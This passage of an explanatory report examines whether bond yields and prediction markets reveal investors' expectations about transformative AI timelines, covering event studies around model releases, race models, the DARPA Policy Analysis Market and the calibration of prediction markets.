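The main reason to take the first reading seriously is that such profits are possible. A trader can profit as soon as other investors change their minds, without waiting for transformative AI to arrive. Even a trader who expects extinction can profit this way, whereas an event contract on extinction could never pay its winner. But a trader who is right about AI in 2045 can still lose money for twenty years, so mispricing at long maturities might last.

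### Long-term yields in 2026

Long-term yields have risen a good deal since the post. In May 2026, the 30-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). It had fallen somewhat by early June, but on 3 September, MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) described long-term yields as reaching multiyear highs.

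These are nominal yields, which include compensation for inflation. The 30-year yield was also around 5% in 2007. If investors expect inflation of 2 to 2.5%, a nominal yield of 5% implies a real yield of roughly 2.5 to 3%, perhaps a point higher than at the end of 2022. The formula gives 3% for an economy growing at an ordinary 2%, so this level doesn't suggest that investors expect explosive growth. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

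The rise since 2022 could still partly reflect AI. But analysts who spoke to Reuters attributed the May rise to inflation fears, changing expectations of Federal Reserve policy and borrowing by technology companies, which had raised $250 billion in debt markets by early June. Dallas Fed economists estimated that AI borrowing in 2026 could expose investors to as much as an eighth of the long-term interest-rate risk that Treasury borrowing adds. This borrowing pushes yields up whether or not the data centres become profitable, though companies' spending on AI also reflects what they expect from it. MSCI doubts that the effect on Treasuries is large, because investors have begun to treat AI companies' bonds less like government debt.

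Investors may also be more worried about the government's finances. Lustig (2026) argues in *America's Risky Debt* that they now pay a smaller premium for the safety of Treasuries, and that the Federal Reserve's interventions obscure investors' view of fiscal policy. If so, part of the increase in real yields is compensation for fiscal risk, and anyone using the formula, which assumes a perfectly safe bond, would mistake it for growth or fear.

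### Yields around AI model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how yields change around AI news, which avoids the problem of interpreting their levels. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Inflation, elections and bank failures also move yields, but if they are unrelated to the release dates, their effects should roughly average out.

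They tracked Treasuries and inflation-linked bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. Many of these windows overlap, especially in 2025, which had 16 of the 30 release dates. So they estimated an average effect for each day relative to a release, allowing effects to add up where windows overlapped, and then summed these daily averages over the window.

Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after the release. Most of it began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, wrongly says that bond prices fell. Prices rose, because they move in the opposite direction to yields. A 0.1-point drop in yield raises the price of a 30-year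 bond with a single payment by about 3%.

Thirty dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce such a large movement. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same, and repeated the analysis for each set. In another, they kept the release dates fixed and shifted the whole yield series forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test doesn't assume that laboratories choose their dates independently, but it needs extra data at the end, which leaves only 22 release dates.

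They also separated good news about AI progress from bad, using the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system. They counted a release as good news if the median date moved earlier in the 15 trading days on either side of it, and as bad news if the date moved later. This gave 17 good-news dates and 13 bad-news dates. The table shows the probability that a movement at least as large would occur by chance, after a correction for testing many maturities at once.

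| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Good news | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Good news | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Bad news | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Bad news | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The result is fairly convincing for good news over the shorter window and weaker elsewhere. Over the shorter window, the ten-year Treasury yield also tended to fall further when the Metaculus forecast moved further towards the present, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Over the longer window the correlation was 0.15, which could easily be chance.

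The good-news result holds when any single date is removed, including the release of GPT-4 four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Removing some combinations of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. Andrews and Farboodi also compared the releases with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, technology conferences and Treasury auctions, and the fall around good news still stood out at long maturities.

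Yields didn't rise on bad news, though they would be expected to if investors reacted to good and bad news in opposite ways. One explanation is that the bad news wasn't very bad. On a different Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the bad-news dates and 1.3 points around the good-news dates.

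*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of this research, used a smaller sample from 2023 and 2024 (15 dates by MIT Sloan's count, 17 by Kung and colleagues') and included the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The newer version moves DeepSeek to a robustness check, adds releases from 2022 and 2025, and replaces simple medians with the regression described above. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model to interpret the falls in yields as lower expected growth, a smaller chance of extreme outcomes, or both. They now treat these as two of several explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data.

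### Why good AI news might lower yields

| Explanation | How good AI news lowers yields | Expected economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lower growth | People expect to consume less later, so they save more now | Falls |
| Fewer extreme outcomes | Abundance or extinction looks less likely, so saving is more worthwhile | Need not change |
| Demand for safe assets | Gains go to wealthy savers, or other households become more cautious | Can rise |
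| Safer government debt | Faster growth brings in more tax revenue | Rises |

Around the average release, real yields for periods more than ten years ahead fell by about 0.098 percentage points. If lower expected growth explains the whole fall, the formula with a risk aversion of 2 implies that expected annual growth fell by half as much, 0.049 points. If a lower chance of extreme outcomes explains it all, their yearly chance fell by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that greater uncertainty about growth was responsible.

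These are small changes for one release, but over 30 releases they add up to 1.47 points of annual growth or 2.93 points of annual risk. It's hard to believe that progress in AI led investors to cut most of an ordinary 2% growth rate from their forecasts. Farboodi suggested to MIT Sloan that investors may fear lost jobs and greater inequality, but said she and Andrews had no specific evidence for this.

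The explanation based on extreme outcomes has a similar problem. A yearly risk can't fall by 2.93 percentage points unless it was at least that high, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, since that yield also had to reflect impatience and ordinary growth. Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary Treasuries with inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability shouldn't affect their relative price. That price did change at long maturities, so extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation.

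Investors can want more safe assets without becoming pessimistic about the economy. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. This explanation challenges Chow and colleagues' reply about inequality. AI might also enrich people who save much of what they gain and put some of it into bonds.

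*Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, offers some support for this explanation. It attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to a decline in the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. That decline could reflect greater demand for safety, but also less worry about the government's ability to pay.

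Kung and colleagues favour the fiscal explanation. The government ultimately repays its debt from the revenue left after all spending except interest. Using rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office, they report that productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower each year for a decade would reduce revenue by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, so owning Treasuries is also a bet on growth.

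They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of the debt by $1.3 trillion and lower nominal yields by about 0.7 points, if investors hadn't already priced any of it in. Real rates rise with growth in this calculation, but the improvement in public finances lowers yields by more. On these figures, the 0.09-point fall they report over 15 days would take a rise of only about 0.013 points in expected growth, which is much more believable than the revisions above. The estimate is rough. Elsewhere, the post puts the fall in yields for the same case at 1.01 points, and it gives two different figures for how strongly revenue responds to growth.

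If good AI news made US debt safer, the price of insurance against a US default should fall. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price around releases. They looked only at five-year insurance, but five-year yields fell too, so the result counts against the fiscal explanation without ruling it out. Congress could also spend the windfall on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

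Some models predict that rates will rise. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, a household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, even at a lower return on productive capital. Despite the extra saving, interest rates in the model rise and diverge from the return on capital. Maresca concludes that this could happen well before any breakthrough. Another model by the same economist, with different assumptions about who gains from AI, predicts that rates will fall.

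### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the 2025 study to 47 model releases, of which 24 were closed models, which a company runs on its own servers, and 23 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Over 15 trading days on either side of a release, long-term yields fell around closed models and rose around open ones, by roughly 0.1 points in each case. Across all the releases combined, the effect was close to zero.

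This complicates using yields to measure AI progress, because open and closed models rely on similar technology and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both. Björkegren found that the bond response did not differ meaningfully with a model's performance, its distance from the frontier, or whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later. That last finding conflicts with the split between good and bad news in the 2026 study, although the samples differ. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

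Investors may believe that open models spread the gains more widely or lead more firms to borrow and invest. The release dates may also have coincided with unrelated market movements. Björkegren warns that all of these results rest on little data, and the rises around open models are harder to distinguish from the general trend than the falls around closed ones.

### From a yield to a date

In principle, bond yields could give a full timeline. If AI left everyone either dead or with all they wanted, money would no longer matter, and a bond that matured after the AI arrived would be worthless to its owner. If the chance that such AI arrives before a bond matures is p, investors would pay only 1 − p times what they otherwise would for the bond. For a bond that matures in h years, this adds about −ln(1 − p)/h to the yearly yield.

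| Chance of arrival before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 13.9 points | 4.6 points |

Yields on bonds with successive maturities would then work like a series of event contracts with successive deadlines. The Metaculus forecast in 2026 gave a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036. If investors shared that forecast and expected general AI to bring abundance or extinction at once, ten-year real yields would be about 14 percentage points above normal. Actual yields are far lower. Investors must expect that general AI will come later, that its effects will be slower or less extreme, or that the gains will go mostly to people who don't set the price of safe bonds.

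To get a date, however, we need to know what yields would be without AI. Suppose the ten-year real yield is 3%. If it would otherwise be 2%, the implied chance of arrival within ten years is about 10%. If it would otherwise be 1%, the chance is 18%, and if it would be 3% anyway, the chance is zero. For a 30-year bond, an extra percentage point implies a 26% chance of arrival within 30 years.

Nobody knows this baseline to within a percentage point. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, estimates that shifts in capital supply and demand lowered the natural real rate in advanced economies by about five percentage points over half a century. Using inflation-linked bonds removes most of the effect of expected inflation, but not the effects of changes in fiscal risk, saving or investment demand. Yields can therefore provide evidence that people don't widely believe there is a 50% chance of abundance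 or extinction within ten years, but yields are too imprecise to distinguish belief in a 5% chance from belief in a 15% one.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Chow and colleagues treat low yields as evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon. But if good AI news lowers yields, as it seems to have done around closed models, low yields could partly reflect growing confidence in AI. Andrews and Farboodi couldn't distinguish good news from bad using yields alone, so they needed the Metaculus forecast.

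## The case for keeping market prices out of AI decisions

Event contracts and bond yields both give planners only a very uncertain date for AGI. Opponents of using market prices doubt that a better date would help much. Some argue that a good plan shouldn't depend on the date. Others worry that publishing a date changes how fast companies and governments act, or that betting on dangers reduces public trust and produces forecasts that officials ignore.

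### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues at RAND want governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, not as "point estimates to optimize around". Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan, or another attack like 9/11, without first agreeing on how likely it is. A scenario warrants a plan if it is plausible, would do great harm, and would catch the government unprepared. By that standard, officials should have a plan for AGI arriving within a few years even if most of them expect it later.

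The RAND team trusts the direction of AGI forecasts much more than their specific dates. Over the past five years, expert surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier arrival, and the team rates this shift as a highly robust signal. It gives specific dates a low rating because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI and modest changes in assumptions can move a model's forecast by decades. In its view, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 makes little operational difference.

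Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND text, and the researchers then checked and revised it. The researchers noticed no consistent slant in the models' errors, but all three companies have a stake in the subject.

The argument also relies on preparation costing much less than the damage it could prevent. Suppose a government can spend $50 million on a team that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and the team will prevent $1 billion of damage if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 but achieve nothing otherwise. The government should fund the team if the chance of arrival is above 5%, because the damage prevented would then exceed the team's cost on average. If the price of a contract on AGI arriving by that date rose from 10 cents to 60 cents, the decision would stay the same. A testing team would probably be useful without AGI too, which lowers the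 threshold further.

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this reasoning. Premature rules can favour large companies over startups, hold back open-source development and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. People can also justify almost any precaution by pointing to a large enough catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate policies that make sense on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and tracking capabilities, from those that depend on the timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements, which assume that AGI is close.

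For the second kind, they would watch what AI systems can do. Planners should revisit their assumptions when, say, AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. These events should prompt a reassessment, not an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached near-perfect scores on tests meant to stay difficult for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these results. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people disagree about what it means when a system crosses one, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. A price trigger has the same problems and also depends on the traders being right.

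But governments have to decide how much to prepare, as well as whether to. Suppose the government in the example could instead spend $300 million on a larger programme that prevents $2 billion of damage. The table shows the expected net value of each option.

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | $50 million team | $300 million programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$50m | −$100m |
| 25% | +$200m | +$200m |
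| 60% | +$550m | +$900m |

Preparing is right in every row, but the larger programme is the better choice only if the chance is above 25%, and it loses money at 10%.

The value of finishing a programme sooner also depends on the odds. In the invented example used earlier, the prices were 20 cents for arrival by the end of 2027, 35 cents by the end of 2028 and 57 cents by the end of 2030. A programme that is ready at the end of 2027 covers arrivals from 2028 to 2030, which have a 37% chance. One that is ready a year later covers only 2029 and 2030, which have a 22% chance. If the government cares only about arrivals up to 2030, the slower programme must prevent about 1.7 times as much damage in the cases it covers to be equally valuable.

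Planners do seem to care about this. Sarma and colleagues cite 2024 wargames in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

Unlike forecasting, watching capabilities gives a government no time to prepare before a capability exists, so a government that needs two years to respond will be two years late. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, the most consequential decisions may have to be made before the evidence is available. The evidence may not be very good either, because AI companies hold the best data on how far they have automated their own research, and models may have seen the questions on public tests during training.

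The objection therefore works well for cheap preparations that would be useful on many timelines. It is much weaker for programmes that are expensive or take years to build, because planners then need some estimate of the odds, even if they don't get it from a market.

### Forecasts that change the pace of AI

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore called Moore's law, his observation about the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The semiconductor industry adopted it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms expected to fall behind if they didn't keep up.

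Sarma and colleagues think an AGI forecast could work in a similar way. A short timeline may speed up development by attracting money and talent, while a long one may reduce investment or make officials complacent. They think a shared date could also help people coordinate safety research and regulation. But their only worked example is Moore's law, which concerned an industry that could choose to meet the forecast by spending more, and nobody knows whether AGI developers could do the same.

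An AI timeline has reached a senior official in at least one documented case. In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that the EU had negotiated its current budget believing AI wouldn't come close to human reasoning until about 2050. She said the Commission now expected this "already next year" (The National, 2025).

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked to see the evidence. The Commission replied about three months later that it had relied on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the experts the Commission cited were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University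 of Montreal.

More than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, and the number of signatories later passed 200. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, complained that the Commission was relying on the views of American technology executives. The list of experts mostly supports their complaint, although it includes Bengio, an academic. The Commission told RTÉ that it was only saying progress had outpaced older forecasts, not predicting human-level AI within a year. Its spokesperson said responsible planning means "preparing for different scenarios", which is close to RAND's advice.

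This case shows that executives' forecasts can end up in a budget speech, but not that they changed EU spending. The campaigners also argued that such statements feed a speculative bubble and weaken the Commission's ability to regulate AI companies, but the speech is not evidence of either effect.

The effect on investors is harder to trace, because AI companies are both forecasters and investors. When Sarma and colleagues wrote, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the largest single AI project of the 1980s boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. The four companies' spending looks like a forecast that transformative AI is fairly near, and they have a lot to lose if they're wrong.

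The companies that spend the most on AI often make the boldest predictions, so their spending and their predictions aren't independent. A bold prediction can help a company raise money for data centres, and other people may then take the data centres as evidence for the prediction. A trader who buys a contract on AGI after a big investment announcement may just be repeating the company's forecast.

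Companies may also invest because they're afraid of falling behind. Suppose new data centres cost $100 billion and will earn $300 billion if transformative AI arrives soon, and nothing otherwise. A company with no rivals should build only if it thinks the chance is above 33%. Now suppose a company without data centres would lose $700 billion of its existing business to a rival if the AI arrives. Building would then be worth $1 trillion if the AI arrives, so the company should build at any chance above 10%. An outsider who sees the construction can't tell which calculation the company made.

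### What the race models show

The most serious worry about published timelines is that they make companies or countries race and neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

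A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. However, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

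s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A large μ means more, because cutting corners matters less when the teams' capabilities differ widely.

If every team knows every capability, the leader will be as cautious as it can be without the second team trying to overtake it. Its safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A close race is therefore very dangerous. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams.

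| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row, which is why Armstrong and colleagues call information a hazard. But companies that test their own systems are no longer totally ignorant, so the last two columns are the more relevant comparison. Which of the two is safer varies by row. In the third row, publishing capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

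Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, so the state with the higher score will probably win but might not. They find that public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. A state that learns it is far behind may compete less, but two states that learn they are close will cut corners on safety. Nobody knows how much luck affects the real AI race or how hostile its developers are to one another, so neither paper can establish whether openness would make that race safer.

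More importantly for market timelines, neither model includes a date. The teams learn about each other's capabilities but not how far away the AI is. The models therefore don't show that a short timeline makes a race more dangerous, though it might. The contracts closest to these models are the popular ones on which company will have the best AI model, because their prices give some evidence of who is ahead. But rivals can test each other's released models, so they probably learn little from the price.

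Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States put development of the atomic bomb ahead of safety partly because it was uncertain about the German programme. They also cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. This was one man's view in hindsight, but it suggests that better information can slow a race as well as speed it up.

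There is even less evidence about complacency. Von der Leyen's remark implies that the EU negotiated a budget with 2050 in mind, but she didn't say what the EU would have done if it had expected an earlier date. A market could encourage delay because the price of a contract on AGI arriving by a fixed deadline drifts down as time passes without AGI. A legislator who wanted to postpone a bill could present that fall as a sign that AGI had become less urgent.

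Defenders of markets reply that executives' forecasts already influence officials, and that a market would at least let people bet against those forecasts. In August 2025, three months after von der Leyen's speech, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was July 2032. An adviser who had compared that date with the executives' forecasts might have produced a more careful speech. Metaculus isn't a market and its question isn't about "human reasoning", but the example shows that a public forecast can differ greatly from the companies' forecasts. The Metaculus forecast may not have been more accurate, since by 2026 forecasters had moved the median more than a year earlier.

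This is a good reply as long as the traders think for themselves. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. They also note that people with a stake in AI companies might trade to influence the price. In either case, the price would reflect the executives' forecasts and make them look more objective. If a decision is also linked to the price, traders must predict the decision too, which makes the price harder to interpret.

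### The Policy Analysis Market

The US government has already tried to set up a market on dangerous events, but politicians ended it before trading began. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding research on prediction markets in 2001. One of its projects, the Policy Analysis Market, was to cover eight countries in the Middle East. Robin Hanson, who worked on the project, explains in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that traders would have forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth every quarter, along with American involvement there.

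The designers were most interested in combinations of these. A trader could have bet, for example, on how moving US troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries. People now want this kind of conditional forecast for AI policy. Such combinations were difficult to trade. In an early test, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days. The team then developed an automated market maker, and in laboratory experiments six traders used such systems to set 255 prices in five minutes.

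On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the project. *A Case for Terror Futures?* (2003) quotes Wyden calling it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism". *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) reports that newspapers the next day used words such as "grotesque" and "unbelievably stupid". The Pentagon cancelled the project that day. The team had planned to start registering 100 testers three days later and to open to the public in January.

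Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people could bet on individual terrorist attacks, and that nobody in Congress asked the team whether this was true. The planned contracts included one on total Western casualties from terrorism. But the project's website gave the senators some grounds for their claim. Wyden's press release, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, listed the overthrow of Jordan's king, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack among the possible bets. Hanson confirms that the last two appeared on a sample screen, where a colleague had put them as colourful examples.

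In his release, Wyden objected that bidders would have profited from coups and assassinations. A trader could also, in principle, help cause the event they had bet on. Hanson notes that the project limited each bet to a few tens of dollars, far too little to pay for an attack. But such small stakes also give informed people little reason to trade, and the team was already worried about attracting too few traders. In *A Case for Terror Futures?*, Hanson also defended the project by arguing that ordinary intelligence work involves paying unsavoury people, whereas the market only collects what people know.

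The cancellation doesn't clearly show what the public would accept, because DARPA had placed the project in an office whose funding the Senate had already voted to end that summer. The office also ran Total Information Awareness, a programme that had alarmed the Senate over privacy.

Private exchanges have since gone much further than the Pentagon planned to. Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks, with $3.8 billion traded. They include 199 markets on armed conflicts that settle every day or week. Politicians have evidently not stopped people from betting on wars, but a defence ministry needs voters to trust its judgment in a way that a company taking the bets doesn't.

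The objection is also stronger for some contracts than for others. Betting on whether a company will announce AGI is no more distasteful than betting on its share price. But a regulator that wanted to use market prices to keep the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack below 5% would need a contract that paid people if the attack happened, and might have to subsidise the trading, which is much closer to what the senators condemned. A government could avoid most of the problem by sponsoring contracts only on capabilities and having its own analysts assess harms, but it would then have no market forecast of the harms it most wants to prevent.

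### Why officials haven't used the prices

The practical objection is that large prediction markets now exist and have changed very little. In his January 2026 column in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalled predicting that such markets would revolutionise society, then wrote, "I don't feel revolutionized." He didn't blame inaccuracy, since he thought the several thousand people who had put $6 million into a market on whether Ayatollah Khamenei would lose power had probably found the best available probability.

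Alexander suggested that officials may rarely need a probability, and also that people may not have caught on to prediction markets yet. Articles about the protests in Iran, for example, didn't mention the Khamenei market, though it addressed the question most readers would ask first. The second explanation already looks weaker, because later in 2026 Asterisk's reviewer found that mainstream media were increasingly citing Polymarket, yet still saw little sign that anyone was acting on most of its useful forecasts.

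Alexander also wondered whether the exchanges offer the wrong questions. He listed some that are central to important disagreements, including whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI, whether AI will be misaligned, and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Some of his questions take many years to settle, others depend on a condition, and others are hard to settle at all. He thought solutions might exist, but sports betting gives exchanges little reason to look for them.

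Sarma and colleagues have a similar explanation for why officials neglect forecasts in general. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether a particular policy would change that chance. The researchers recommend asking how timelines would differ under different policies. Metaculus has tried such questions, but Asterisk reports that potential users didn't adopt the answers. That counts somewhat against the RAND explanation, although the questions were also technically awkward for forecasters.

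A more basic difficulty, according to the reviewer, is that people often already have accurate information, and the harder constraints on acting wisely are social and political. A minister who accepts that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 still has to win a vote and find the money, and a market can't help with either. By contrast, the energy traders and shipping companies that followed the odds on the Iran war had commercial decisions to make as the odds changed, and didn't need a parliament's permission.

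All this is a reason to doubt that governments would use better AI markets if someone paid to create them. A good price is still worth checking, since doing so takes almost no effort. Alexander also suggested that the markets have had an effect nobody has noticed, by making people less sure of extreme predictions. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because an official who becomes a little more cautious after checking Polymarket before a meeting probably won't record it.

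## How accurate are market forecasts of AI, and how far ahead?

Researchers have checked hundreds of thousands of prediction-market contracts against their outcomes. Most were about sport, cryptocurrency or politics, and many had only days or weeks left to run. Inferring an AI timeline from market prices requires contracts on events several years away, and hardly any contracts like that have resolved.

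### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. But a calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless. Suppose three out of ten contracts pay. One forecaster gives all ten a 30% chance. Another gives 60% to five of them, including the three that pay, and 0% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second knows much more.

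The Brier score captures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.21 and the second 0.12. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting systems, treats as the score of an uninformed forecaster.

But a forecaster can score below 0.25 just by giving everything a low probability, if most of the events never happen. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares forecasts with the base rate, the share of events that happened. The Brier skill score makes this comparison on a scale where 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect. In the example, the first forecaster has a skill of 0 and the second has 1 − 0.12/0.21, or 0.43.

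Raw scores also don't show which platform is most accurate, because the platforms ask different questions. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reported an average Brier score of 0.130 on 4,862 Metaculus questions, 0.155 on 20,319 Manifold questions and 0.158 on 7,123 Polymarket questions, but the Metaculus questions may have been easier. Asterisk's reviewer tried to compare the platforms in 2026 and found too little overlap between their questions.

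### Accuracy by horizon and volume

The most detailed study of horizon is Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fitted the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds implied by the price

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so unlikely events cost too much and likely ones too little.

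On Kalshi, the average b was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before. If a is zero, a price of 20 cents at the longer horizon corresponds to a true chance of about 14%. b also varied a lot by subject. It was 1.73 for politics, where a 20-cent price would correspond to a true chance of 8%, and 0.96 for entertainment, where it would correspond to about 21%. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b across subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise.

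This is good evidence that long-dated prices need some adjustment, but we can't use it to work out how much to adjust a price for AGI by 2030. None of Le's six Kalshi categories is technology, and the longest horizon group includes both contracts with five weeks left and contracts with three years left.

More trading seems to make longer-running markets more accurate. Asterisk's reviewer examined 5,703 resolved markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that could have been useful to someone. Among markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume were more accurate. In shorter markets, volume made no statistically significant difference. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and hasn't improved since. A subsidy that increased trading in AI timeline contracts might make them more accurate, though the reviewer measured accuracy no earlier than 90 days before a market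 settled.

*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average error of 2.6 percentage points a week before resolution in 152 of Polymarket's busiest markets. This figure is less informative than it looks, because the group included only markets whose price was within 25 points of the outcome at that time, which guaranteed a small average error.

The accuracy of low prices matters for AI forecasts because contracts with early deadlines often trade at a few cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar overall, which suggests that the prices were too high, although the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The loss was 6 cents per dollar when each contract had equal weight, but buyers gained 4 cents when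 related contracts were grouped and each group had equal weight. The result also depended on the weighting in the technology category, which received 1.1% of the money. A 5-cent AI contract therefore isn't necessarily overpriced.

### "Will it happen by" questions

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) examines a problem with Metaculus that is directly relevant to AI timelines. It sorts 2,005 resolved Metaculus questions by whether the answer would arrive on a scheduled date, as an election result does. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve Yes at any time, but it usually can't resolve No until the deadline passes.

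Forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated on scheduled questions. Events they gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time, compared with only 17.1% on deadline questions. The gap remained after Hoga and Lehmann balanced the topics and compared each forecaster's answers on the two kinds of question.

One proposed explanation for forecasts that are too high is impatience. Metaculus awards reputation points as soon as a question resolves, so a forecaster who wants points sooner cares more about being right if the event happens early. Suppose the true chance is x and the forecaster values points from a Yes w times as much as points from a No. The best forecast to report is wx / (wx + 1 − x), which is above x whenever w is above 1.

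The same incentive makes forecast dates too early. Suppose a forecaster is certain an event will happen within the next ten years and thinks it is equally likely at any moment in that period. If they discount rewards by 10% a year, their best strategy is to report a median of 3.8 years instead of 5.

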